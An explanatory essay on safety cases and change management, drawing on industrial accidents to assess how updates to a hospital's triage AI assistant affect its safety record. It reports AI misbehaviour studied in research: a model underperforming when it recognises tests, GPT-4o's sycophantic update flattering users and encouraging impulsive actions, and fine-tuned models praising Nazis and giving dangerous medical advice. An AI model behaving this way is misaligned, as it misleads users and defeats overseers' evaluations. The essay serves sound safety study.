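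Hazard analysis offers some protection because an analyst doing STPA has to explain how a patient could come to harm, rather than show that everything is fine. The hospital could give the analysis to people who did not write the safety case and have them check whether the case addresses each scenario the analysis identified. Mylius recommends this kind of cross-check for AI companies.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

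Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, began to adopt safety cases around 2024. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and in September 2025 it extended this practice to some large internal deployments. The following month, Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and had METR, an independent evaluator, review it.

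Government researchers have mostly worked on methods. Britain's AI Security Institute has helped write sketches of safety cases, including the one that Mylius analysed. Lee and her colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have produced templates for AI safety cases and tried them on a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts.

The underlying hazard analysis is often less rigorous than the format suggests. Mylius found in 2025 that companies identified hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and that none described a systematic method.

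Buhl and colleagues sketched what a safety case for a frontier model might contain. The objective in their sketch is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million per year. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event, so the case has to depend on argument. The sketch uses an "inability argument", in which experts decide which capabilities a catastrophe would require and tests show that the model lacks them. The argument fails if the model recognises the tests and underperforms. It also cannot be used once a model has the required capabilities, and the developer must then argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use those capabilities.

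Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases from older industries do not transfer easily. Engineers can check a finished aircraft against a detailed specification, but a model that learns from examples has no such specification. Often there is also no agreed right answer to test the model against, so developers may fall back on claiming that it is no worse than whatever people used before. That claim is weaker, particularly if nobody showed that the earlier system was safe.

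A traditional safety case also assumes a bounded use. A railway signal controls trains on a known stretch of track, but a chatbot may get questions about medicine or explosives and requests to write software. Engineers know from long experience most of the ways a valve can fail, but users of a new model may discover a failure that nobody had listed.

The hospital can write a fairly traditional safety case about how it uses the assistant, even if the company that built the underlying model cannot write one about everything the model might do. The assistant has one job in one department, nurses can overrule it, and doctors can usually establish afterwards which patients were urgent. However, as Lee and colleagues note, the hospital cannot assume that the model stays the same.

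### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case can account for later changes to a model by including an expiry condition. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for improvements that developers expect after the assessment, covering a year of better prompts and supporting software, and some further training. Once the model improves by more than the buffer allows, the developer must prepare a new case.

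Lee and colleagues want to keep safety cases continuously up to date, building on proposals for "dynamic" safety cases, in which software links each claim to current measurements. Developers would use one tool to revise the case after every test or design change. Regulators or accredited reviewers would use another to check it, and a registry would store each approved version so that auditors could see what had changed. The system is mostly a design so far, and the one case study cannot show whether it would prevent accidents.

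The hospital could do a simpler version of this with its table. When the April version arrives with a retrained model, the hospital would reopen the claim about missed patients. It would also reopen the claim about nurses, because the new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. The claim that the department can cope without the assistant still holds. If the supplier only rearranges the screen, the assistant is as accurate as before, but the hospital should check again that nurses notice wrong rankings. The STPA diagram shows which control actions and feedback a change affects. If the supplier will not say what it changed, the hospital has to reopen every claim that depends on the assistant's behaviour.

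Automatic monitoring can detect that nurses are late with their rechecks, but it cannot easily detect that 30 minutes has become too long because a faster-moving disease has reached the city. A screen full of green ticks could also give false assurance, as the Nimrod's paperwork did, so somebody still has to reread the arguments.

Rewriting a case every month is a lot of work, and Mylius suggests language models could do part of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model for STPA, and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included a report that mixes results from different model versions without anyone noticing, a doctored system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. If the hospital used such a tool, it would need to record which model wrote each part of the safety case and have a person check every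 claim the tool proposed to close.

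## Why a changed design loses its safety record

When a new version of the assistant arrives, the hospital has to reopen every part of its safety case that the change might affect. Engineers in older industries also repeat their safety analysis after each change, because a safety record describes one design used in one way. They learned this from accidents that began with a seemingly minor change to a working system.

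### The temporary pipe at Flixborough

The Nypro chemical plant at Flixborough, in the north of England, heated a flammable liquid called cyclohexane under pressure in a row of six reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed downhill. On 27 March 1974 staff found the fifth reactor leaking, and the next morning they found a crack about six feet long. Managers decided that day to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart.

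According to the Court of Inquiry's *The Flixborough Disaster*, hardly anyone saw the pipe as more than a routine plumbing job. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were at different heights, so fitters welded three lengths of pipe with two bends. They attached each end to a bellows, a flexible section that lets pipework expand. Staff checked that a straight pipe of that width could carry the flow and withstand the pressure, but did no calculations for a bent pipe between two bellows. The pressure produced sideways forces that the bellows could not safely take. Nobody consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against such an arrangement, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor.

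The pipe held for two months. On 1 June the pressure and temperature rose higher than they had since the pipe was installed, though no higher than careful operators might have allowed, and it burst. The cyclohexane formed a cloud and exploded. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, reports 28 deaths, 18 of them in the control room.

Managers had assumed that the pipe would not weaken the plant. The Court thought the original plant was well designed and blamed a modification "which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant.

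An earlier change had cracked the reactor. Staff had sprayed it with cooling water to dilute small leaks, and nitrates in the water corroded the steel. Mundy points out in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that even a formal review might have missed this danger unless it included both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew about corrosion. The plant's staff had changed too. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the senior managers were chemical engineers with no training in mechanical engineering.

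Chemical companies now use a procedure called management of change. Someone describes the proposed change, people from several disciplines assess its risks, and a manager approves or rejects it. The greater the remaining risk, the more senior the manager must be. Temporary changes have an expiry date. The procedure should cover changes of staff as well as equipment. Some companies have a faster route for emergencies, with a full review afterwards. Mundy warns that a slow procedure can delay safety improvements and tempt people to bypass it.

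### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. It could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. For X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times stronger and placed equipment in the beam's path to convert it to X-rays and spread them evenly. If that equipment was out of position, the beam could kill the patient.

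AECL, the manufacturer of the Therac-25, had reused software from two older machines. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that those machines had hardware interlocks, separate devices that stopped the beam if the equipment was in the wrong position. AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks on the Therac-25. After the accidents, related faults turned up in the software of the older Therac-20, where the interlocks had kept them from injuring anyone. The software's good record had therefore depended on hardware that the Therac-25 did not have.

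A Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one prescribed, so she resumed the treatment. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, spent a day trying to reproduce the malfunction but could not, and the hospital put the machine back into service.

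In its 1983 safety analysis of the machine, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, but did not explain where the number came from.

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) conclude that software that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. Fixing each bug as it appeared did not make the Therac-25 safe. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machine in Yakima, Washington, but it injured a patient three months after the modification. Leveson and Turner advise engineers to write down the reasons for their design decisions, so that nobody undoes one by accident.

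### Ariane 5

In 1996, software written for Ariane 4 produced a number that shut down Ariane 5's guidance computers. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the number to a function that aligned the guidance system before lift-off and had no use afterwards. On Ariane 4, this function ran for about 40 seconds into the flight so that controllers could quickly resume a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds. They used it for this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the function, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

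Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. One variable that depended on this speed grew too large for its 16-bit storage, which holds numbers only up to 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, because they believed that physical limits or a large margin would keep the other three small. This was true of the speed variable on Ariane 4's flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. They also left the real units out of the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified.

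The software was dangerous on Ariane 5, even though nobody had changed it, because the rocket was different. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it moved its assistant unchanged to a children's ward and relied on the assistant's record with adults.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as a variant of it. Under a regulation called the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show compliance with the relevant standards only for the changed parts of the aircraft and any areas they affected.

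One new part was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. Boeing designed it as a fairly mild system for tight turns at high speed, then made it much more forceful when modifying it to act at low speed as well. The FAA (2022) lists several safety issues with MCAS, including that it relied on a single sensor, could repeat its command, and had too much power over the aircraft's tail. A faulty sensor could therefore make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

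A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the certification. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), the panel accepts that Boeing and the FAA followed the rule. The rule worked for separate changes, but it did not adequately address how changes add up, how systems affect one another, or how pilots respond. Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019) quotes the panel's finding that the documents sent to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

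A Special Committee (2020) appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation asked a wide range of experts whether certifying the 737 MAX as a new design would have made it safer, and they all said no. They included FAA staff and Boeing engineers, who had an interest in that answer. But their reasoning makes sense, because inspecting parts that had worked for decades would probably not have revealed a flaw in a new one. The committee still wanted manufacturers to examine how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft, and how successive changes add up over time. The FAA had amended the 737's original certificate 13 times.

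### How airliners became so reliable

Airliners are extremely safe, even though every new airliner is a changed design. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) sets out why this should be impossible and then offers an explanation.

No test can run long enough to confirm aviation's target of no more than one critical failure in a billion hours, and failure rates calculated from backup systems depend on how independent those systems are. Engineers also have to judge which features of the real world a test must reproduce. To test whether an engine can survive a flock of birds, for example, they run it at full power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

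Small doubts of this kind matter little if a system is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, but if it is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, the main danger may be something that nobody thought to test. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls the problem a "march of nines". Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.99 percent to 99.999 percent, requires engineers to anticipate events that are ten times rarer.

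Airliners have reached the target anyway. Downer cites a calculation that someone taking one random flight every day would have to do so for 19,000 years before a fatal crash became more likely than not.

He attributes this to three practices that work only in combination. One is service experience. Manufacturers sell thousands of nearly identical aircraft, and airlines fly many of them for 20 hours a day, so even rare faults show up. Another, which he calls recursive practice, is investigating each failure and using the findings to refine the design. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests had not revealed this weakness, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

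The third practice is design stability. Aircraft manufacturers change a proven design only in small steps and avoid new technology until others have used it for a long time. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised to save a lot of fuel, but manufacturers adopted them only after air forces had used them for decades.

Design stability keeps the other two practices useful. Experience with one model is a guide to the next only if the two are alike, because most lessons are very specific. Investigators might learn how metal weakens around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, but that doesn't help someone design an aircraft without those rivets. To predict a new model's reliability, a regulator needs only a similar older model and a good record of its failures, but engineers who want to improve on that reliability must also learn from those failures.

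### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Downer's counterexample is Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, a higher cruising altitude and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. In 27 years of service it had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000, but the 14 Concordes that carried passengers made only about 50,000 flights. Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights over the same period, and at Concorde's rate they would have had more than 4,600 fatal crashes.

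A single crash is weak evidence of an aircraft's crash rate. According to JATR, airliners recently averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. An aircraft that safe would have about a 2 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights, roughly the number Concorde made. Airliners crashed more often in Concorde's day, so bad luck is a somewhat better explanation than the 2 percent figure suggests. But even if Concorde had never crashed, the rule of three would only have put its crash rate below about one in 17,000 flights, so regulators could not have learned from its service record whether it was as safe as an ordinary airliner.

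Downer thinks nuclear reactors are in the same position. About 400 were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the beginning of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. They come in several basic types, each with several generations, and builders adapt each plant to its site.

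After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from others. Downer replies that if accidents at one plant are irrelevant to another, then years of safe operation at one plant are irrelevant to another too. He cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, a far higher rate than official calculations predicted.

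He concludes that nobody can know a reactor's reliability the way regulators know an airliner's, and that reactors are probably less reliable than regulators calculate. Governments should therefore study what a meltdown would do as well as how likely it is, prepare for larger evacuations, and reconsider putting several reactors on one site. They might also reconsider whether to use nuclear power at all. An industry that built hundreds of identical reactors could learn faster, but all of them would share any flaw in the design.

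### Whether fast learning can replace stability

Downer argues that small doubts about tests become important when an engineer promises a billion hours without failure, because the engineer is then claiming near certainty. For most technology, he agrees with scholars who think such doubts matter little in practice. Edward Constant, for example, observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time," and Walter Vincenti argued that engineers want things that are useful rather than certain knowledge.

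A more serious difficulty is that nobody has defined a small change. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many engineers regarded composite airframes as a radical innovation. Downer takes this as a sign of the industry's caution, but if changes count as small when they succeed and radical when they fail, no accident record could count against the theory. He admits that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification". The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of a familiar aircraft, yet two crashed within five months. Downer attributes this to avoidable design errors and a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. If he is right, a long pedigree is not enough to make a design safe, and outsiders may struggle to tell when the culture behind it has weakened.

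A product with enough users might gain experience so quickly that its design doesn't need to stay the same for as long. Suppose an online assistant answers 100 million requests a day and its developer replaces it every month. A fault that affects one request in a million would appear about 100 times on the first day. If a type of failure never occurred in the month's three billion requests, the rule of three would put its rate below one in a billion, a level that aviation took decades to demonstrate.

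This works for failures that users notice at once and the developer can tolerate, such as outages of large online services. Wrong rankings in a hospital are harder to notice. If 100 hospitals used the same assistant and each saw 600 urgent patients a month, a month without a miss would support an upper limit of one miss per 20,000 urgent patients. But if doctors took six weeks to find out which patients had been urgent, the supplier would have replaced the version before anyone knew how well it had performed.

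Fast reporting also doesn't guarantee a fast remedy. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for 737 MAX pilots, but the aircraft kept flying and a second one crashed four months later. Aviation probably has the best system of any industry for learning from accidents, and it still did not prevent a repetition. Some failures, such as a reactor meltdown near a city, are too harmful for an industry to rely on learning from the first one.

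A large fleet that reports failures quickly can therefore make up for a design that keeps changing, provided the failures are visible and fairly harmless. It helps much less with failures that are rare, slow to appear or catastrophic, which are the main reason for a conservative gate.

### When one version's record supports the next

The old version's safety record can sometimes count as evidence for a new version. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) work out when it can in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. Let $X_A$ be the unknown chance that the old version fails on any one use, and $X_B$ the same chance for the new version. They ask how sure an engineer can be that $X_B$ is below a required limit after the old version has worked many times without failing.

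The engineer might begin by believing that the new version is probably no worse:

$$P(X_B \le X_A) = 0.9.$$

This is weaker than it sounds because it leaves open when the other 10 percent applies. Suppose the hospital's limit is one missed emergency in 1,000, and the engineer thinks there are two possibilities.

| Possibility | Probability | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|---|
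| The old version is mediocre and the update improves it | 90% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The old version is excellent and the update damages it | 10% | almost none | 1 in 200 |

At first the engineer is 90 percent sure that the new version meets the limit. The hospital then reports that the old version ranked 3,000 urgent patients without a miss. A mediocre version would manage this only about once in 400 attempts ($0.998^{3000} \approx 0.0025$), so the old version was almost certainly excellent, and the update has almost certainly damaged it. The probability that the new version meets the limit is now

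$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0025}{0.9 \times 0.0025 + 0.1 \times 1} \approx 0.02.$$

Favourable evidence about the old version has reduced the engineer's confidence in the new one from 90 percent to 2 percent. These numbers are extreme, but the effect also appears in the worst cases that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues analyse. In one, confidence in the new version rises until the old one has worked about 500 million times without failing, then begins to fall.

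The engineer can avoid this with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The new version must be no worse with probability $\varphi$, however good or bad the old one really is:

$$P(X_B \le X_A \mid X_A = x) = \varphi \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Under this condition, in their example, more safe operation of the old version always increases confidence in the new one, up to a ceiling. If the old version's record is very long and the new version has worked $n$ times without failing, the lowest confidence consistent with the engineer's beliefs is

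$$c = \frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^n},$$

where $p$ is the required limit and $\varepsilon$ is a stricter failure rate that the engineer already has some reason to think each version meets. Before anyone has used the new version, $n$ is zero and $c$ equals $\varphi$. So no record of the old version, however long, can make the hospital surer of the new version than it is of the change.

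The old record can still save a lot of testing. With $\varphi = 0.9$, a limit of one miss in 1,000 and a stricter rate of one in 10,000, the new version would have to rank about 830 urgent patients without a miss for the hospital to be 95 percent sure that it met the limit. If the hospital could not use the old record and was only 50 percent sure that the new version met the stricter rate, the new version would have to rank about 3,300 urgent patients without a miss.

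Engineers can reasonably believe a change is an unconditional improvement when they leave the existing system alone and add an independent safety device that can only trigger a safe action. The new system should then fail only when the old one would have failed too. The engineers still can't be certain, because they may have made a mistake in the analysis. AECL made the opposite kind of change when it kept the old software and removed the interlocks.

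A retrained model seldom meets the condition. Retraining may correct some wrong rankings and introduce others, and it may do the most damage to a version that was already very good. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that developers also change self-driving cars to improve performance, but that these changes don't necessarily make the cars safer. Repeated updates weaken the argument further. If each monthly update has a 90 percent chance of making the assistant no worse, and the chances are independent, the chance that none of a year's 12 updates made it worse is only 28 percent.

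### Investigating accidents without blame

Learning from failures depends on people being willing to report them. Hassan Shahidi, head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, described aviation's approach in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. Under the rules of the United Nations' aviation agency, investigators try to establish what happened and prevent it from happening again, rather than assign blame or liability. Shahidi thinks this culture is particularly relevant to AI.

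The Therac-25 shows what can happen when a machine's users don't learn of earlier accidents. After the first accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine had overdosed anyone else. By his account, AECL's staff said they knew of none. Leveson points out that they must have known of the overdose in Hamilton, seven months earlier, and around that time they also learned of a lawsuit over another. If the physicist had known of these overdoses, he might not have returned the machine to service so soon.

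An investigation that doesn't assign blame can still report unwelcome findings. The Flixborough Court of Inquiry declined to divide the blame between individuals, but it described the company's omissions in detail, and the company admitted responsibility for them. Downer stresses that aviation had to build up a willingness to accept findings of fault, which organisations naturally resist.

Investigators also need evidence that survives the accident. The explosion at Flixborough destroyed the control room and its records, and engineers have argued ever since about what finally burst the pipe. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes a later theory that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and suddenly turned to steam. The Court recommended that plants install recorders like an aircraft's black box. The Ariane investigators were luckier, because they recovered both guidance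 units near the launch pad, read their memory and reproduced the failure on the ground.

To reproduce a wrong ranking, the hospital would need the exact version of the assistant, its instructions, and everything it had read about the patient. If the supplier had deleted the March version, investigators could only test the April one, which might rank the same patient correctly for reasons nobody understood. The supplier should therefore keep old versions working for at least as long as an investigation might take.

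The findings must also apply to whatever the hospital uses next. Rounded windows suit any pressurised aircraft, but a finding about how the March version misread an abbreviation may be useless once the supplier retrains the model. Lessons about the surrounding system last longer, such as the finding that nurses recheck the queue less often when the assistant's answers sound confident. The hospital can preserve part of the specific lesson by adding the case and several variations to the tests every later version must pass. A version that passes may still make the same mistake when a patient's notes use different words.

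## How updates change the behaviour of AI systems

The size of an update to an AI system is a poor guide to how much the system's behaviour will change. An aircraft engineer can usually judge the size of a change by what was replaced, such as a seat cover or a wing. But an AI developer may retrain a model and leave nearly all its answers as they were, or add a sentence to its instructions and change thousands of them. To know whether the old version's safety record still applies, the hospital needs evidence of how much updates change behaviour in practice.

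### What can change and who can see it

At least three organisations can change the hospital's assistant: the company that trained the underlying model, the supplier that built the assistant from it, and the hospital itself.

| Part | Example of a change | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training sets | The model company retrains the model | The model company, and others only if it tells them |
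| Instructions | The supplier tells the assistant to give shorter reasons | The supplier |
| Settings | The supplier cuts the reasoning the model does before answering, to save money | The supplier |
| Tools | The hospital connects the assistant to its laboratory results | The hospital and the supplier |
| Retrieved data | The hospital rewrites a guideline that the assistant looks up | The hospital |
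| Memory | The assistant stores a note about a past patient | Anyone who reads the notes, which may be nobody |
| Safeguards | The model company tightens a filter on questions about overdoses | The model company |

None of the three can see every change, and a hospital that rewrites a guideline may not think of this as an AI update.

Companies also sometimes change a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes from outside the company. Some services report the probability the model gave to each candidate for its next word. The researchers requested a single word from 189 services every hour for more than four months and checked whether those probabilities changed. They estimated that tracking one service for a year costs 14 cents, compared with $332 for a method based on a standard exam.

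The nine companies' services had 37 changes in about 43 years of combined tracking, or nearly one per service per year. Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, had 2.2 a year and OpenAI had none. By the rule of three, OpenAI's 6.9 years without a change are compatible with a rate as high as about 0.4 a year. The method can't show whether a change mattered, since a harmless adjustment to the computers might also shift the probabilities.

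*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced change, the model described in a company's compliance documents may no longer be the one its customers are using.

### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how a model's behaviour changes between versions. It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions. GPT-4's behaviour changed a great deal between the two versions.

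| GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly said whether a number was prime | 84% | 51% |
| Wrote code that ran as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Gave an opinion when a survey asked for one | 98% | 22% |
| Passed questions on a US medical licensing exam | 87% | 82% |
| Answered sensitive questions it should have refused | 21% | 5% |
| Answered them when a user tried a known trick for getting round refusals | 78% | 31% |

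Some of these figures make the June version look worse than it was. Its code score fell because it put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70 percent of the June programs worked, a higher share than in March. In the prime test, the June version classified nearly every number as composite, when half of them were prime. A test with only composite numbers would have given it an almost perfect score. But a company whose software needed code without the marks would still have found that software broken in June, even though more of the programs themselves worked.

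The medical exam result is the most relevant to the hospital. GPT-4's score fell by about 4 points, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed, so between 4 and 8 percent of all its answers went from right to wrong and up to 4 percent went from wrong to right. Some of this change is chance, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 their opinion survey twice, the March version's answers differed on 2.8 percent of questions and the June version's on 7 percent.

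The behaviour of newer models still changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Claude versions on programming tasks. Database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks that required a strict data format did not, and one version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python.

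### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after several kinds of review, then withdrew it within days. It announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT a year earlier. For each update, staff test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them. In the final stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

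Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users whether or not they are right. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, tests on stored questions, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems.

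OpenAI also has expert testers who talk to each new model. They did not name sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI still released the update, which had good results, because users had liked it. It later called that the wrong decision. Like Roger Boisjoly before the *Challenger* launch, the testers had a worry that they could not quantify.

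The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

A larger trial would probably not have stopped OpenAI from releasing the sycophantic model. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like sycophantic answers, so more users would only have made OpenAI more certain of a misleading result. Staged release works when somebody can recognise the failure in the data, but nobody was measuring sycophancy in this case.

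OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It had clearly misjudged the size of this update, but its conclusion that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" goes too far, since most of its updates did not end this way. The review also dealt better with separate changes than with their combined effect, a weakness that the international panel had found in the certification of the 737 MAX.

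### Regressions hidden by averages

An update can raise a model's score and still make it fail on cases that the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) call these cases "negative flips" in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*.

Suppose the hospital runs both versions of its assistant on the records of 10,000 past patients. Accuracy rises from 95 percent to 96 percent, but for 2 percent of the patients, the old version's ranking was correct and the new version's is wrong.

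| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The score improved because the update corrected 300 mistakes and introduced only 200. Those 200 make up half of the new version's mistakes, and the staff have never seen them before. If the old version tended to underrate elderly patients who had fallen, the nurses had probably learned to check those patients themselves, but they have no such habit for the new mistakes.

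The update could also make the assistant more dangerous even though it is more accurate, because the new mistakes may be more serious than the old ones. For example, the 300 corrected patients may have been mild cases that the old version put in the urgent queue, while 20 of the 200 newly misjudged patients may have been having heart attacks when the new version put them in the routine queue.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions:

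$$D = \Pr\big[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big],$$

where $g(x)$ is the outcome a version chooses for request $x$. With only two queues, the hospital's figure is $(300 + 200)/10{,}000$, or 5 percent, although accuracy moved by only one point. The hospital does not need to know the right answers to calculate this, so it can do so on the day a version arrives. A nurse who reviewed those 500 patients would see all 200 of the new mistakes, but none of the 200 that both versions made.

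The measure misses changes that leave the outcome the same. A patient might stay in the routine queue while the assistant's stated reason changes from "no sign of a stroke in the notes" to "not a stroke". A nurse could easily take the new wording as a diagnosis.

Sheng and Lu studied real updates to small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and counted negative flips, which are tasks that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. The old versions solved 43 to 125 of one set of programming problems, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. One update changed a model's answer about the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale to the howler monkey. *MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study, found negative flip rates above 60 percent in some updates, and more flips where the average improvement was small.

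These were weak models by current standards. High accuracy limits the number of flips, because a version that ranks 96 percent of patients correctly can make new mistakes on at most 4 percent. That limit is far too loose to reassure a hospital that tolerates only one missed emergency in 1,000.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

An update can also change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for these flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

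Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they found no such effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore did not seem to explain the effect.

The effect is real but varies with the questions asked and the model trained. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original team reported misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting answers, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen beforehand. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models twice on the same kind of code. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned both times.

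In the study, the models learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven training runs that produced this wider misbehaviour, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. This finding is useful to a developer who already checks for misalignment during training, but one who tests only the skill would have no reason to stop early.

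Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced this misalignment by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer.

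Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues compared activity inside GPT-4o before and after the training and found a feature linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this view, a model learns what villains are like from its original training text, and the bad examples push it towards acting like one.

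*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did. The form of the training data therefore seems to matter as well as its subject.

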